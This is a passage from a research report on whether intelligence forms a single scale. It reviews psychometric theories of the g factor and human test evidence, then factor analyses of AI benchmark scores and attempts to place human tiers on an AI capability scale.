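We first rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1. Variance measures how spread out the scores are, and the three tests together have a variance of 3. Next we look for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between people. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise we could inflate the result just by choosing large weights. The tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The variance of this weighted sum is

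(1/3) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.5) = 2

The six is there because each of the three pairs counts twice. The weighted sum therefore accounts for 2 of the 3 units of variance, and this share, 67%, is called the variance explained. Two further dimensions, uncorrelated with the first and with each other, account for 0.5 units each.

The 67% overstates how much the three tests have in common. If they were uncorrelated, the first dimension would still explain 33% of the variance, because it could match one of the tests. The share also depends on the number of tests. With k tests that all correlate at r, it is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, so at a correlation of 0.5, ten tests would give 55% and a hundred would give about 50%. This kind of dimension, called a principal component, picks up some of what is peculiar to each test as well as what the tests share. A method that models only the shared part would attribute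 half of the variance in each test to a common factor.

According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component of people's scores on a set of mental tests typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance. Anyone who argues for several abilities has to explain why one number captures so much of the variance, and about half of it remains for proponents of a single scale to explain.

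### What produces the general factor

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the dispute about g by comparing temperature with an economic index. Readings from several thermometers correlate because the temperature causes all of them, but an economic index only summarises many figures and does not cause them. If g is like temperature, something in the mind or brain makes a person better or worse at everything, whereas if g is like an index, it is only a convenient average. According to the paper, a century of research has produced no agreement on what that something would be. Candidates include mental energy, mental speed, working memory and brain size.

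Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist who argued with Spearman for decades, showed that the same correlations could arise with no general ability. Suppose a mind contains 1,000 small abilities, which he called bonds. The bonds are independent, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another. Each test draws on a random half of the bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500. Any two tests share about 250 bonds, half of those each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. Three such tests give the table above and a first component that explains 67% of the variance.

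Tests can also use different shares of the bonds. If two tests use shares p and q, their expected correlation is √(p × q), so tests that use 81% and 49% of the bonds should correlate at 0.63. Spearman's model gives the same figure for two tests whose correlations with g are 0.9 and 0.7. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary fitted both models to data in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) and called them "statistically indistinguishable". Shalizi also says in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) that correlations can't distinguish the two, although he suggests that other patterns in the scores might.

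Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson only renamed general ability, because every bond can contribute to any test and the bonds are therefore general intelligence cut into pieces. He also objects that hard problems require steps in the right order, which more bonds would not supply. His first objection is partly right. The total of a person's bonds correlates with each of the half-sized tests at 0.71, just as g would, so we could rank people by it. But the two models make different predictions when only part of a mind changes. If training strengthened only the 500 bonds that one test uses, scores on a second test would rise by about half as much, and scores on a task that used none of those bonds would not rise. A system could therefore become excellent at one thing without gaining any general ability.

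Brain injuries are a problem for Thomson's model, at least in its simplest form. Damage to a random collection of bonds should weaken many abilities a little, but patients sometimes lose one very specific ability and keep the rest. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck used this as an argument against Thomson. It is also evidence against concluding from g that the mind has one all-purpose mechanism, because it shows that a person can lose one ability while keeping others that correlate with it across a healthy population.

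A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of more words. Van der Maas and his colleagues borrowed an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit from each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

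Here xᵢ is the current level of an ability and aᵢ is its growth rate. Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help from other abilities, and it depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help it gets from ability j. Growth stops when xᵢ equals Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, where the sum is the total help from the other abilities.

Suppose vocabulary and reasoning help each other with a strength of 0.2. A child with a limit of 10 for both ends up at 12.5 for both. A child with a vocabulary limit of 15 and a reasoning limit of 10 ends up at 17.7 for vocabulary and 13.5 for reasoning. Her reasoning is better than the first child's only because her vocabulary is better. If the two limits vary equally and independently across a large population, the adult abilities have a correlation of about 0.38. Without the mutual help, the correlation would be zero.

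*Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites some direct evidence for this process, from research in which growth in vocabulary improved children's reasoning with visual patterns, and vice versa. Mutualism also predicts that abilities become more closely correlated as children develop, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) analysed data on 17,979 American children who took tests of mathematics, reading, science, working memory and mental flexibility up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. The tests' correlations with g neither rose nor fell systematically. For mathematics, the correlation was 0.88 at the start and 0.84 at the end. Meanwhile, a separate factor for mathematics rose from almost nothing to 0.38, presumably because some children had put more into the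 subject than others. Specific abilities therefore emerged while the general factor stayed roughly the same.

Process overlap theory, which the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, modifies Thomson's account. In their theory, tests draw more often on general mental processes, such as controlling attention, than on processes specific to words or shapes. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that the general factor then emerges from this overlap, with no need for a separate cause called g. Kovacs and Conway also treat the general processes as a bottleneck. Someone who cannot keep track of the instructions will fail a word problem however many words they know, much as one bad worker ruins the product in Kremer's model.

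The choice between these accounts matters less for describing test scores than for predicting what happens in a mind that grew up differently. Most researchers describe scores with a hierarchy. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, describe the standard version, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. It has individual tests at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, processing speed and short-term memory in the middle, and g at the top. The broad abilities are separate but correlate with one another at roughly 0.6, so the hierarchy partly supports each side in the dispute.

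Sarraf and his colleagues also discuss a puzzle about the hierarchy. Among the broad abilities, fluid reasoning is closest to g, but among individual tests, vocabulary is one of the best measures of g, even though a vocabulary test requires almost no reasoning. One explanation is that people have to work out what most words mean from a few encounters, so a large vocabulary reflects years of successful learning. A program that looked words up in a dictionary would get full marks on the same test, but its score would not be evidence of any other ability.

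### Whether the general factor weakens at high ability

Spearman suspected that g matters less among able people. If he was right, a single scale describes ordinary people better than exceptional ones. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a century of research and found that tests correlate less strongly in groups of higher ability. The size of the difference varies. In *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, researchers split 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their verbal reasoning scores and analysed seven other tests. The first component explained 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers.

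Bardach and her colleagues found a similar but small effect. In their 34 estimates, g weakened as ability rose in 26, strengthened in two, and did not clearly change in six. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component explained more of the variation in scores among low scorers at every age, but most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

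Some of the effect may have causes other than ability. A child who is ill, bored or confused by the language will do badly on every test that day, which makes low scorers' abilities look more closely related than they are. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed in a simulation that such disturbances can produce the whole pattern. The general factor, g, probably weakens somewhat towards the top, but it does not disappear there.

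### Test scores and exceptional achievement

Spearman thought his method could quantify Thomas Carlyle's famous claim that "at bottom, the Great Man is ever the same kind of thing". Carlyle meant that someone with the makings of a great poet could equally have become a great general. Testing such a claim requires measuring differences among very able people, which ordinary school tests cannot do because the ablest pupils get nearly everything right.

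The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, solved this problem by giving twelve- and thirteen-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance test designed for people about four years older. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (2007), Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 participants from the top 1% of ability, more than 25 years after they took the test. Those with higher total scores had accomplished more, and the difference between their mathematical and verbal scores predicted the field. Participants relatively stronger in mathematics were more likely to obtain patents or university posts in science, while those relatively stronger in verbal ability were more likely to publish novels or teach the humanities.

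The same project found that even within the top 1%, participants in the highest quarter for mathematics earned more doctorates, published more scientific papers and held more patents than those in the lowest quarter. So there seems to be no point beyond which more ability stops helping. The study cannot show that ability alone caused these differences, since high scorers may also have received better teaching and gone to better universities. Nor does a high score make great achievement likely. Only a minority of even the highest quarter held a patent, and a patent is a much smaller achievement than general relativity.

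For *The Making of a Scientist* (1953), the psychologist Anne Roe gave specially made tests to 64 eminent American biologists, physicists and social scientists. Her rough conversion to the IQ scale gave medians of 166 for verbal ability, 154 for mathematics and 137 for spatial ability. The mathematical figure excludes the physicists, because the test was too easy for them. Scores varied widely, and the lowest verbal score was 121, which about one person in twelve would reach. Roe warned that the conversion relied on assumptions she had not checked. Her study also cannot show how eminent scientists differ from competent ones, because she did not give the same tests to a matching group of less successful scientists.

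Results like Roe's encouraged the idea that intelligence is necessary for creativity up to a threshold, an IQ of about 120, and makes little difference above it. The evidence is divided. Kyung Hee Kim's *Can Only Intelligent People Be Creative?* (2005) combined 21 studies with 45,880 participants and found no threshold, with an average correlation of only 0.17 between intelligence and creativity test scores. *The Relationship Between Intelligence and Creativity* (2013), by Emanuel Jauk and colleagues, used data from 297 people to estimate where any threshold lay. The threshold was an IQ of about 100 for having two original ideas and about 120 for having many. The study found no threshold for actual creative achievements, which agrees with the results from Stanley's project.

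In most creativity tests, people do things like list unusual uses for a brick. Their answers are weak evidence of novelty because they need not be of any value. The low average correlation between intelligence and creativity scores therefore shows that the two kinds of test measure different things, but it doesn't show how closely intelligence is related to scientific discovery.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in *Creative Productivity* (1997) that a creator's number of successes is roughly proportional to the number of attempts, which implies that great scientists do not have a higher success rate than others. If 2% of the papers in a field become important, a scientist who writes 50 papers can expect one important paper, and a scientist who writes 300 can expect six, along with 294 that matter little.

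This account is incomplete, because people who meet the Einstein standard need not have a high success rate, even in their own field. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, studied the careers of about 2,900 physicists and found that some consistently wrote more influential papers than others. But a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in his or her sequence of papers, which fits Simonton's account. Einstein spent most of his last thirty years on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that did not work. Such a failure differs from a careless pharmacist's mistakes because, although it takes up years of its author's time, colleagues can check the theory before anyone depends on it.

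### Test scores and ordinary work

For the average-worker standard, the relevant evidence is how well test scores predict job performance. For more than twenty years, the usual estimate came from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), which summarised 85 years of research. They put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, based on a US Department of Labor study of over 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The correlation rose with the complexity of the work, from 0.23 in unskilled jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones.

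The raw correlations in such studies are much lower, and researchers raise them to allow for two problems. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, since two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. Employers also hire selectively. If a firm hires only applicants with high scores, its staff differ little in ability, and the correlation among them is weaker than it would be among all applicants. The same distortion affected Guilford's students. The usual correction depends on how much more the scores vary among applicants than among staff. If they are one and a half times as spread out among applicants, a correlation of 0.30 among staff implies one of about 0.43 among applicants.

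Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier researchers had made this correction far too often. In many studies, the people tested were current employees whom the firm had not hired on the basis of the test. Their scores usually vary almost as much as those of applicants, so there is little to correct. When Sackett and his colleagues redid the calculations, the estimate for mental ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31. They concluded that such tests "remain useful" but the relationships are "considerably lower than previously thought". The new estimate for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, was 0.42. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, from SIOP, the American society of industrial psychologists, therefore suggests that structured interviews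 may be the best predictor.

Other specialists have objected that the revision leaves some real distortion uncorrected and takes too little account of job complexity. The true figure for demanding jobs may well be higher than 0.31. But in 2024 Sackett and other colleagues combined studies from this century, covering about 40,000 workers, and arrived at 0.22.

When two employees are picked at random from the same job, the one with the higher test score is the better worker 67% of the time if the correlation between scores and performance is 0.51, 60% if it is 0.31, and 57% if it is 0.22. These figures assume that ability and performance follow bell curves, and chance alone would give 50%. Intelligence matters at work on any of these estimates, but even the highest leaves most of the differences in performance between workers unexplained.

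Conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful, organised and persistent, accounts for some of the differences in job performance that mental ability does not. Schmidt and Hunter estimated its correlation with job performance at 0.31, and the 2022 revision reduced this to 0.19. Of the usual measures of people, it probably comes closest to measuring how reliable someone is, and it is almost unrelated to mental ability. With Schmidt and Hunter's figures, the two together have a correlation of 0.60 with performance, compared with 0.51 for ability alone.

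Adaptability at work has received less attention. Elaine Pulakos and colleagues (2000), in *Adaptability in the Workplace*, sorted about a thousand accounts of workplace incidents into eight kinds of adaptive performance, including handling emergencies, learning new technology and getting on with unfamiliar people. Someone good at one of these would not obviously be good at all of them.

In *Adaptability to Changing Task Contexts* (2000), Jeffrey LePine, Jason Colquitt and Amir Erez tested how people handle unexpected change. Seventy-three people made 75 decisions in a computer simulation, and the rules for a correct decision changed without warning after the 25th and the 50th. Mental ability helped from the start and mattered more after the rules changed. Conscientious people did worse after the changes because of their dutifulness, orderliness and caution, not their ambition or self-discipline.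 The sample was small and the result was unexpected, so it needs confirmation. But it makes sense that someone who follows rules carefully would be slow to notice that they no longer apply. If so, reliability and adaptability may sometimes conflict even in people.

### Why the pattern may not carry over to AI

The evidence for a single human scale is strong for mental tests but weaker for the abilities this report is about. People with high test scores adapt better, achieve somewhat more in science and perform somewhat better at work. But ability barely predicts conscientiousness, so employers still have good reason to ask whether a brilliant applicant turns up on time. High achievers in science can also fail often.

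Each explanation of g also depends on something about people that need not be true of AI systems. If g comes from a property of the whole brain, such as its speed, then an AI system might have a counterpart, since one network does all its tasks. A faster or larger network might be better at everything. If Thomson was right, the correlations depend on how many components tasks share. Multiplying and spotting a mistake in a restaurant bill seem to share many components in a person, but they share none in a calculator.

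Mutualism depends most on human development. A child develops all her abilities together, over many years and within the same limited hours, and each ability helps the others grow. But developers can train an AI system on one kind of task alone. How much its other abilities improve depends on the values of M for that system, which researchers can't infer from studies of children. If those values are close to zero, the system's abilities will be as uneven as its training.

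Krakauer notes that psychologists test samples from a natural population, whereas AI models are a series of designs that engineers built to improve on earlier ones. Models also learn from much of the same text, and developers know which benchmarks their models will face. Some of these differences could make the abilities of AI systems look more closely related than they are. If every new model is better than the last at everything, scores on all benchmarks will correlate even if the underlying abilities are unrelated, just as height and vocabulary correlate among children of different ages.

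## One factor or several in AI benchmark scores

Researchers can apply Spearman's method to AI by treating each model as a pupil and each benchmark as an exam. The correlations between benchmarks are positive and mostly stronger than those between mental tests in people. The cause is less clear, because models also differ in age, size and what their developers trained them to do, and each of these differences could produce a large factor even without a general ability.

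### Three factors or one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models released between 2020 and early 2023. They used scores on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of tests that includes answering questions about a passage, summarising news articles and solving maths problems. The correlation between two tasks averaged 0.56. Three factors gave the best balance of fit and simplicity under the statistical rule they used. They named these factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text).

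Some models were better at one of these abilities than at the others. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX scored highest for language modelling but were mediocre at comprehension and reasoning. Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to do what a user asks, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). Burnell and colleagues concluded that a change to a model might improve one ability and impair another, an effect that schooling rarely has on children.

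Twenty-nine models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three factors fit the scores poorly by the usual standards, although a second statistical method sorted the tasks into nearly the same groups. The three factors are also weaker evidence against a general factor than they seem. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, as most analysts do. Rotation turns the axes so that each task lies close to one of them, which makes the factors easier to name but divides the variance among them. After rotation, comprehension explained 33% of the variance, language modelling 31% and reasoning 17%. Before rotation, a single dimension must explain at least 58%, because the 27 tasks have an average correlation of 0.56 ((1 + 26 × 0.56)/27 ≈ 0.58). The three factors also correlate with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51. The same scores would therefore fit a hierarchy like the one psychologists use for people.

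### Larger samples

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started from the 3,862 models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Many were near copies, since anyone can download a model, adjust it slightly and upload it under a new name. They removed models with very similar scores or names, which left 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge.

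The average correlation between the tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The four human abilities did not describe the scores acceptably, but a general factor did when combined with a smaller factor covering reading and writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor explained about 66% of the variance. Results were very similar in less strictly filtered samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models.

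Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". Gignac and another colleague had argued earlier that language models may show achievement, meaning what they have learned from training, rather than intelligence. Krakauer reads the 2024 result this way, as something close to Cattell's crystallized intelligence, but Ilić and Gignac say the question "remains to be determined". Their data can't settle it, because a general factor would appear whether some models had absorbed more of the same text than others or were better at working things out. Only a test of how fast models learn something new could distinguish these explanations.

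They also propose using the term AGI for the pattern of positive correlations rather than for a level of performance, because general intelligence in people shows up at every level of ability. By that definition, a group of weak chatbots could have AGI. The definition is consistent, but it has little to do with what Altman or Hassabis means by the term.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar result from 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. One factor was enough to account for the scores, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76.

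Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how about fifteen benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If mathematics and coding were separate abilities in these models, the drop would probably be much bigger. But some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so individual correlations are very uncertain.

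Some of the other studies used very different samples. Krakauer had complete scores on five benchmarks for only 19 models, nearly all from leading companies. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used scores from 4,395 freely available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest dimension |
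|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% after rotation, at least 58% before |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | up to 39 | about 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance the tests share |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because they depend on the number and variety of tests and on how much the models differ, and Kearns's figure leaves out variation specific to each test. Even so, nearly all are at or above the 40% to 60% typical of people. A defender of the single-scale view could fairly say that, by the psychologists' own method, AI models seem to fit a single scale at least as well as people do.

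### Progress over time

The passing of time alone can produce a large factor, just as age makes height and vocabulary correlate among children. Suppose skill at maths and skill at translation are unrelated among AI models released in the same year, but developers improve both at the same pace from year to year. A model's score in each subject is then the general level of its year plus a part specific to that model and subject. If the yearly level has a variance of 4 over the period and the specific part has a variance of 1, each score has a total variance of 5. The two subjects share 4 of that, so over the whole period they correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. Among models from a single year, only the unrelated parts vary, so the correlation is zero.

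Ten such skills would give a first component that explains 82% of the variance, with no general ability behind it.

Epoch AI points out that its own correlations have this weakness. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and two models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between tests when a benchmark covers only models from December 2024 onwards.

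Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model lay above or below it. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores. Removing it lowered the average correlation among the five benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first component from 90% to 77%. A straight line removes only steady progress, so if scores rose in jumps, some of the effect remains. But the factor is also large among models that are nearly the same age. For seven models released between April and September 2024, the first component explained 77% of the variance, and Krakauer almost never got one that large when he shuffled the scores at random. Most of Ilić and Gignac's models were also close in age. In the sample of 2,415, the middle half went onto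 the leaderboard within about 99 days of each other. Time therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't fully explain it.

### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

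| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that in 2023 every laboratory was using the same method, training ever larger networks on ever more text, so models differed mainly in how far their makers had taken it. The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved most on hard mathematics and science and less on recalling facts, so a second dimension began to appear.

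This is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, which destroys any real connection between them, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models it would get there more often, and he concedes that his test can't be applied to so few. A second factor did not pass in any of the analyses he could test. Scores near the top of a benchmark are another possible cause. Krakauer notes that a benchmark hardly separates models once they score above 90%, and by 2025 the leading models had reached that level on several of the older ones. When every model gets nearly full marks, the small differences left are mostly due to chance, so they don't correlate across benchmarks.

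The decline from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, on five benchmarks, has slightly better support, but each figure comes from only seven models. A single factor still dominates in both periods.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, with models gaining in one area at the expense of another. After subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces nearly all of this. If a teacher subtracts each pupil's average from that pupil's marks, the results must add up to zero, so a pupil who is above their own average in French must be below it in another subject. With five benchmarks that count about equally, the remaining correlations will average about −0.25 whether or not there is any trade-off.

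Among the remaining correlations, MATH stayed positively related to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K to HumanEval. This may reflect a real difference between solving hard problems and carrying out routine steps accurately. The difference is small compared with the general factor, and Krakauer's evidence for it comes from only 19 models.

### Model size

Models released in the same month can differ greatly in size. Researchers usually measure size by counting parameters, the numbers a network learns during training. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks. Burnell and colleagues found that size correlated with all three of their factors, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size explained about a quarter of the variation in the general factor, with diminishing returns as models grew.

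Kearns argues that earlier researchers mistook model size for ability. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 question sets from BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks include detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and tracking objects that people swap. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance and another with 16%. Size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on the dominant factor. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects several abilities, which in turn produce the scores. It gave two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a third with 14%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor is "illusory".

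The thesis gives good reasons to doubt this. Kearns's new model differs from the standard one by including size and by converting the scores to a different unit. A benchmark score cannot fall much below what guessing would earn or rise above 100%, so the conversion stretches the scale near both limits. On yes-or-no questions, going from 75% to 95% counts as 2.2 units, and going from 95% to 99% counts as another 1.7. Kearns also fitted a version that converted the scores but ignored size, and it split the variance into 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly as the new model did. So the change of unit broke up the dominant factor, and adding size barely changed the split.

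The same answers from the same models can therefore show one dominant ability or two large ones, depending on the units of the scores, and neither unit is obviously right.

Two other results in the thesis suggest that model size doesn't fully explain why benchmark scores correlate. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every question set, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the average among human mental tests. Kearns also used the weaker models' results to predict how the strongest fifth of models would do on each of the 19 question sets. For every set, predictions based on abilities estimated from the other 18 had smaller errors than predictions based on size. Kearns's new statistical model had smaller errors on average than an older method that uses principal components, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

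A more basic problem with treating size as a distortion is that extra parameters make a model more capable, whereas the passing of time does not. If adding parameters improves sarcasm detection, logic and object tracking together, then one property of the whole network is raising many abilities, which is roughly what some psychologists have proposed as the cause of g. Human general intelligence would not be illusory if it were partly due to brain size.

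Someone who believes in several abilities can reply that increasing a model's size might be like lengthening a school day, which gives a child more time for both French and geography without making them one ability. Kearns's three factors fit either account. They begin to rise at different model sizes, with counting and simple parsing early, sarcasm and causal judgement later, and problems with many steps mostly in the largest models. The abilities are separate enough to appear at different sizes, but if they always appear in that order, we could tell quite well from a model's place in the sequence which ones it has.

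Kearns's sample of 4,395 models left out only those with missing results. If near copies were as common in it as Ilić and Gignac found them to be, the sample is equivalent to far fewer than 4,395 independent test-takers.

### What developers train for

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each need their own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

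The scores came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The first component explained about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second component was borderline statistically significant. Its weights were positive for tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, such as operating a computer, doing simulated office work or running a factory in a video game. Its weights were negative for tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

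Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The writer takes this as modest evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is modest partly because many models had never taken many of the benchmarks, and the analysis filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models. An estimated score for one Claude model may therefore have come from other Claude models, which could make the family look more distinctive than it is. Filling the gaps may also have made the general component larger.

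The writer sees better evidence for several abilities in how much developers spend on industry-specific training data. They would have less reason to buy it if training on one thing improved everything else. But this data might also bring broad improvements.

If we live in the contingent world, a large general factor mostly reflects how evenly developers spread their efforts. Google announced Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen benchmarks, and a company that publishes such a table has a reason to improve whichever score looks worst. Ten unrelated abilities would then improve together, as in the example of maths and translation. Their scores would be correlated even among models released in the same month if some companies could afford more of this work than others, so removing the effect of time would not reveal that the abilities were unrelated.

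When test questions get into the training text, a model can score well from memory. Kearns cites studies in which trivial changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores sharply. Companies also choose which models to release and may hold back those that do badly, so the models researchers see are not a random sample of all models.

Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no model has trained on, and testing whether its scores correlate with the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual. Famous benchmarks are also a biased sample, because a benchmark gets more attention when the best models fail on it than when they do as well as expected.

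### What the benchmarks leave out

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The first was Raven's matrices, which are grids of patterns with a piece missing. In the second, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening a box without reason. In the third, the player sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning.

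A model's average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on eleven ordinary benchmarks, as the single-scale view predicts. But one part, Raven's matrices in picture form, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Scores on it correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles, among the six models with results on both. This looks like a separate ability, but the samples are tiny. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

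The picture test may also differ from the others because of eyesight more than reasoning. People find the same problems much harder when they are made of letters and symbols. Nine volunteers got about 44% of the symbolic problems right, while an earlier group got 81% of the picture problems. Models, by contrast, tended to do better with symbols. On one form of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures alone and 0.99 when the same information also came as text. A person who could solve the written version could normally solve it from a drawing too, so this is a fairly large dissociation. Whether it counts against general intelligence depends on how much weight vision deserves, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel thought that question had no correct answer.

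Factor analysis can find only the abilities that its tests measure. Burnell and colleagues warn that their results depend on the tasks in HELM, which don't include creative work such as writing poems or novels. Nearly all of these benchmarks have known answers, as do most mental tests for people, so they leave out novelty. They also barely measure adaptability, since most of the questions are short, self-contained and in formats that developers have seen many times.

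Total scores also leave out reliability, though this is less obvious. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 questions right. One misses the same 20 questions every time, all of them about tax law, and the other misses a different 20 each day. A factor analysis of total scores can't distinguish them. An employer using the first model could give the tax questions to someone else, but one using the second would have to check every answer.

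None of these scales includes people. Krakauer converts his general factor to a score from 0 to 100, where 0 is the weakest of his 19 models (Llama 2 70B Chat) and 100 is the strongest (o1-preview). Neither the average worker nor Einstein took the tests, so the scores can't show where either would stand.

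## People and AI systems measured on the same scale

Researchers can compare people and AI systems on one scale only if both take the same tests. Few people have taken AI benchmarks, and the results are hard to combine because ordinary people have mostly taken the easy ones and experts the hard ones.

### One line with people on it

Epoch AI describes its Capabilities Index as a single "general capability" scale. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that gives a model's expected score at any point on the scale. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human reference levels to a closely related scale by treating each group of people, or human tier, as one more model. Average humans were mostly crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Skilled generalists had an advanced education but answered questions outside their own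 field, while domain experts answered questions inside it. Top performers were exceptional individuals, such as a winner of three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

With all 38 benchmarks included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. The scale measures a benchmark's difficulty by how badly AI models do on it, and researchers designed some benchmarks to be easy for people and hard for models. One of these, VPCT, asks where a ball will end up after rolling down some ramps. Three volunteers got everything right, which counts as very high ability on this scale. The experts had mostly taken difficult science exams and got some questions wrong.

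The lab's researchers removed eight benchmarks of this kind. The tiers then scored in the expected order, with average humans at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, domain experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. GPT-5, then the strongest model on the scale, scored 2.81. A straight line through the best models' scores passed the average human's score in December 2022, the skilled generalist's in February 2024 and the domain expert's in May 2025. If the trend continued, it would reach the top performers' score around October 2027.

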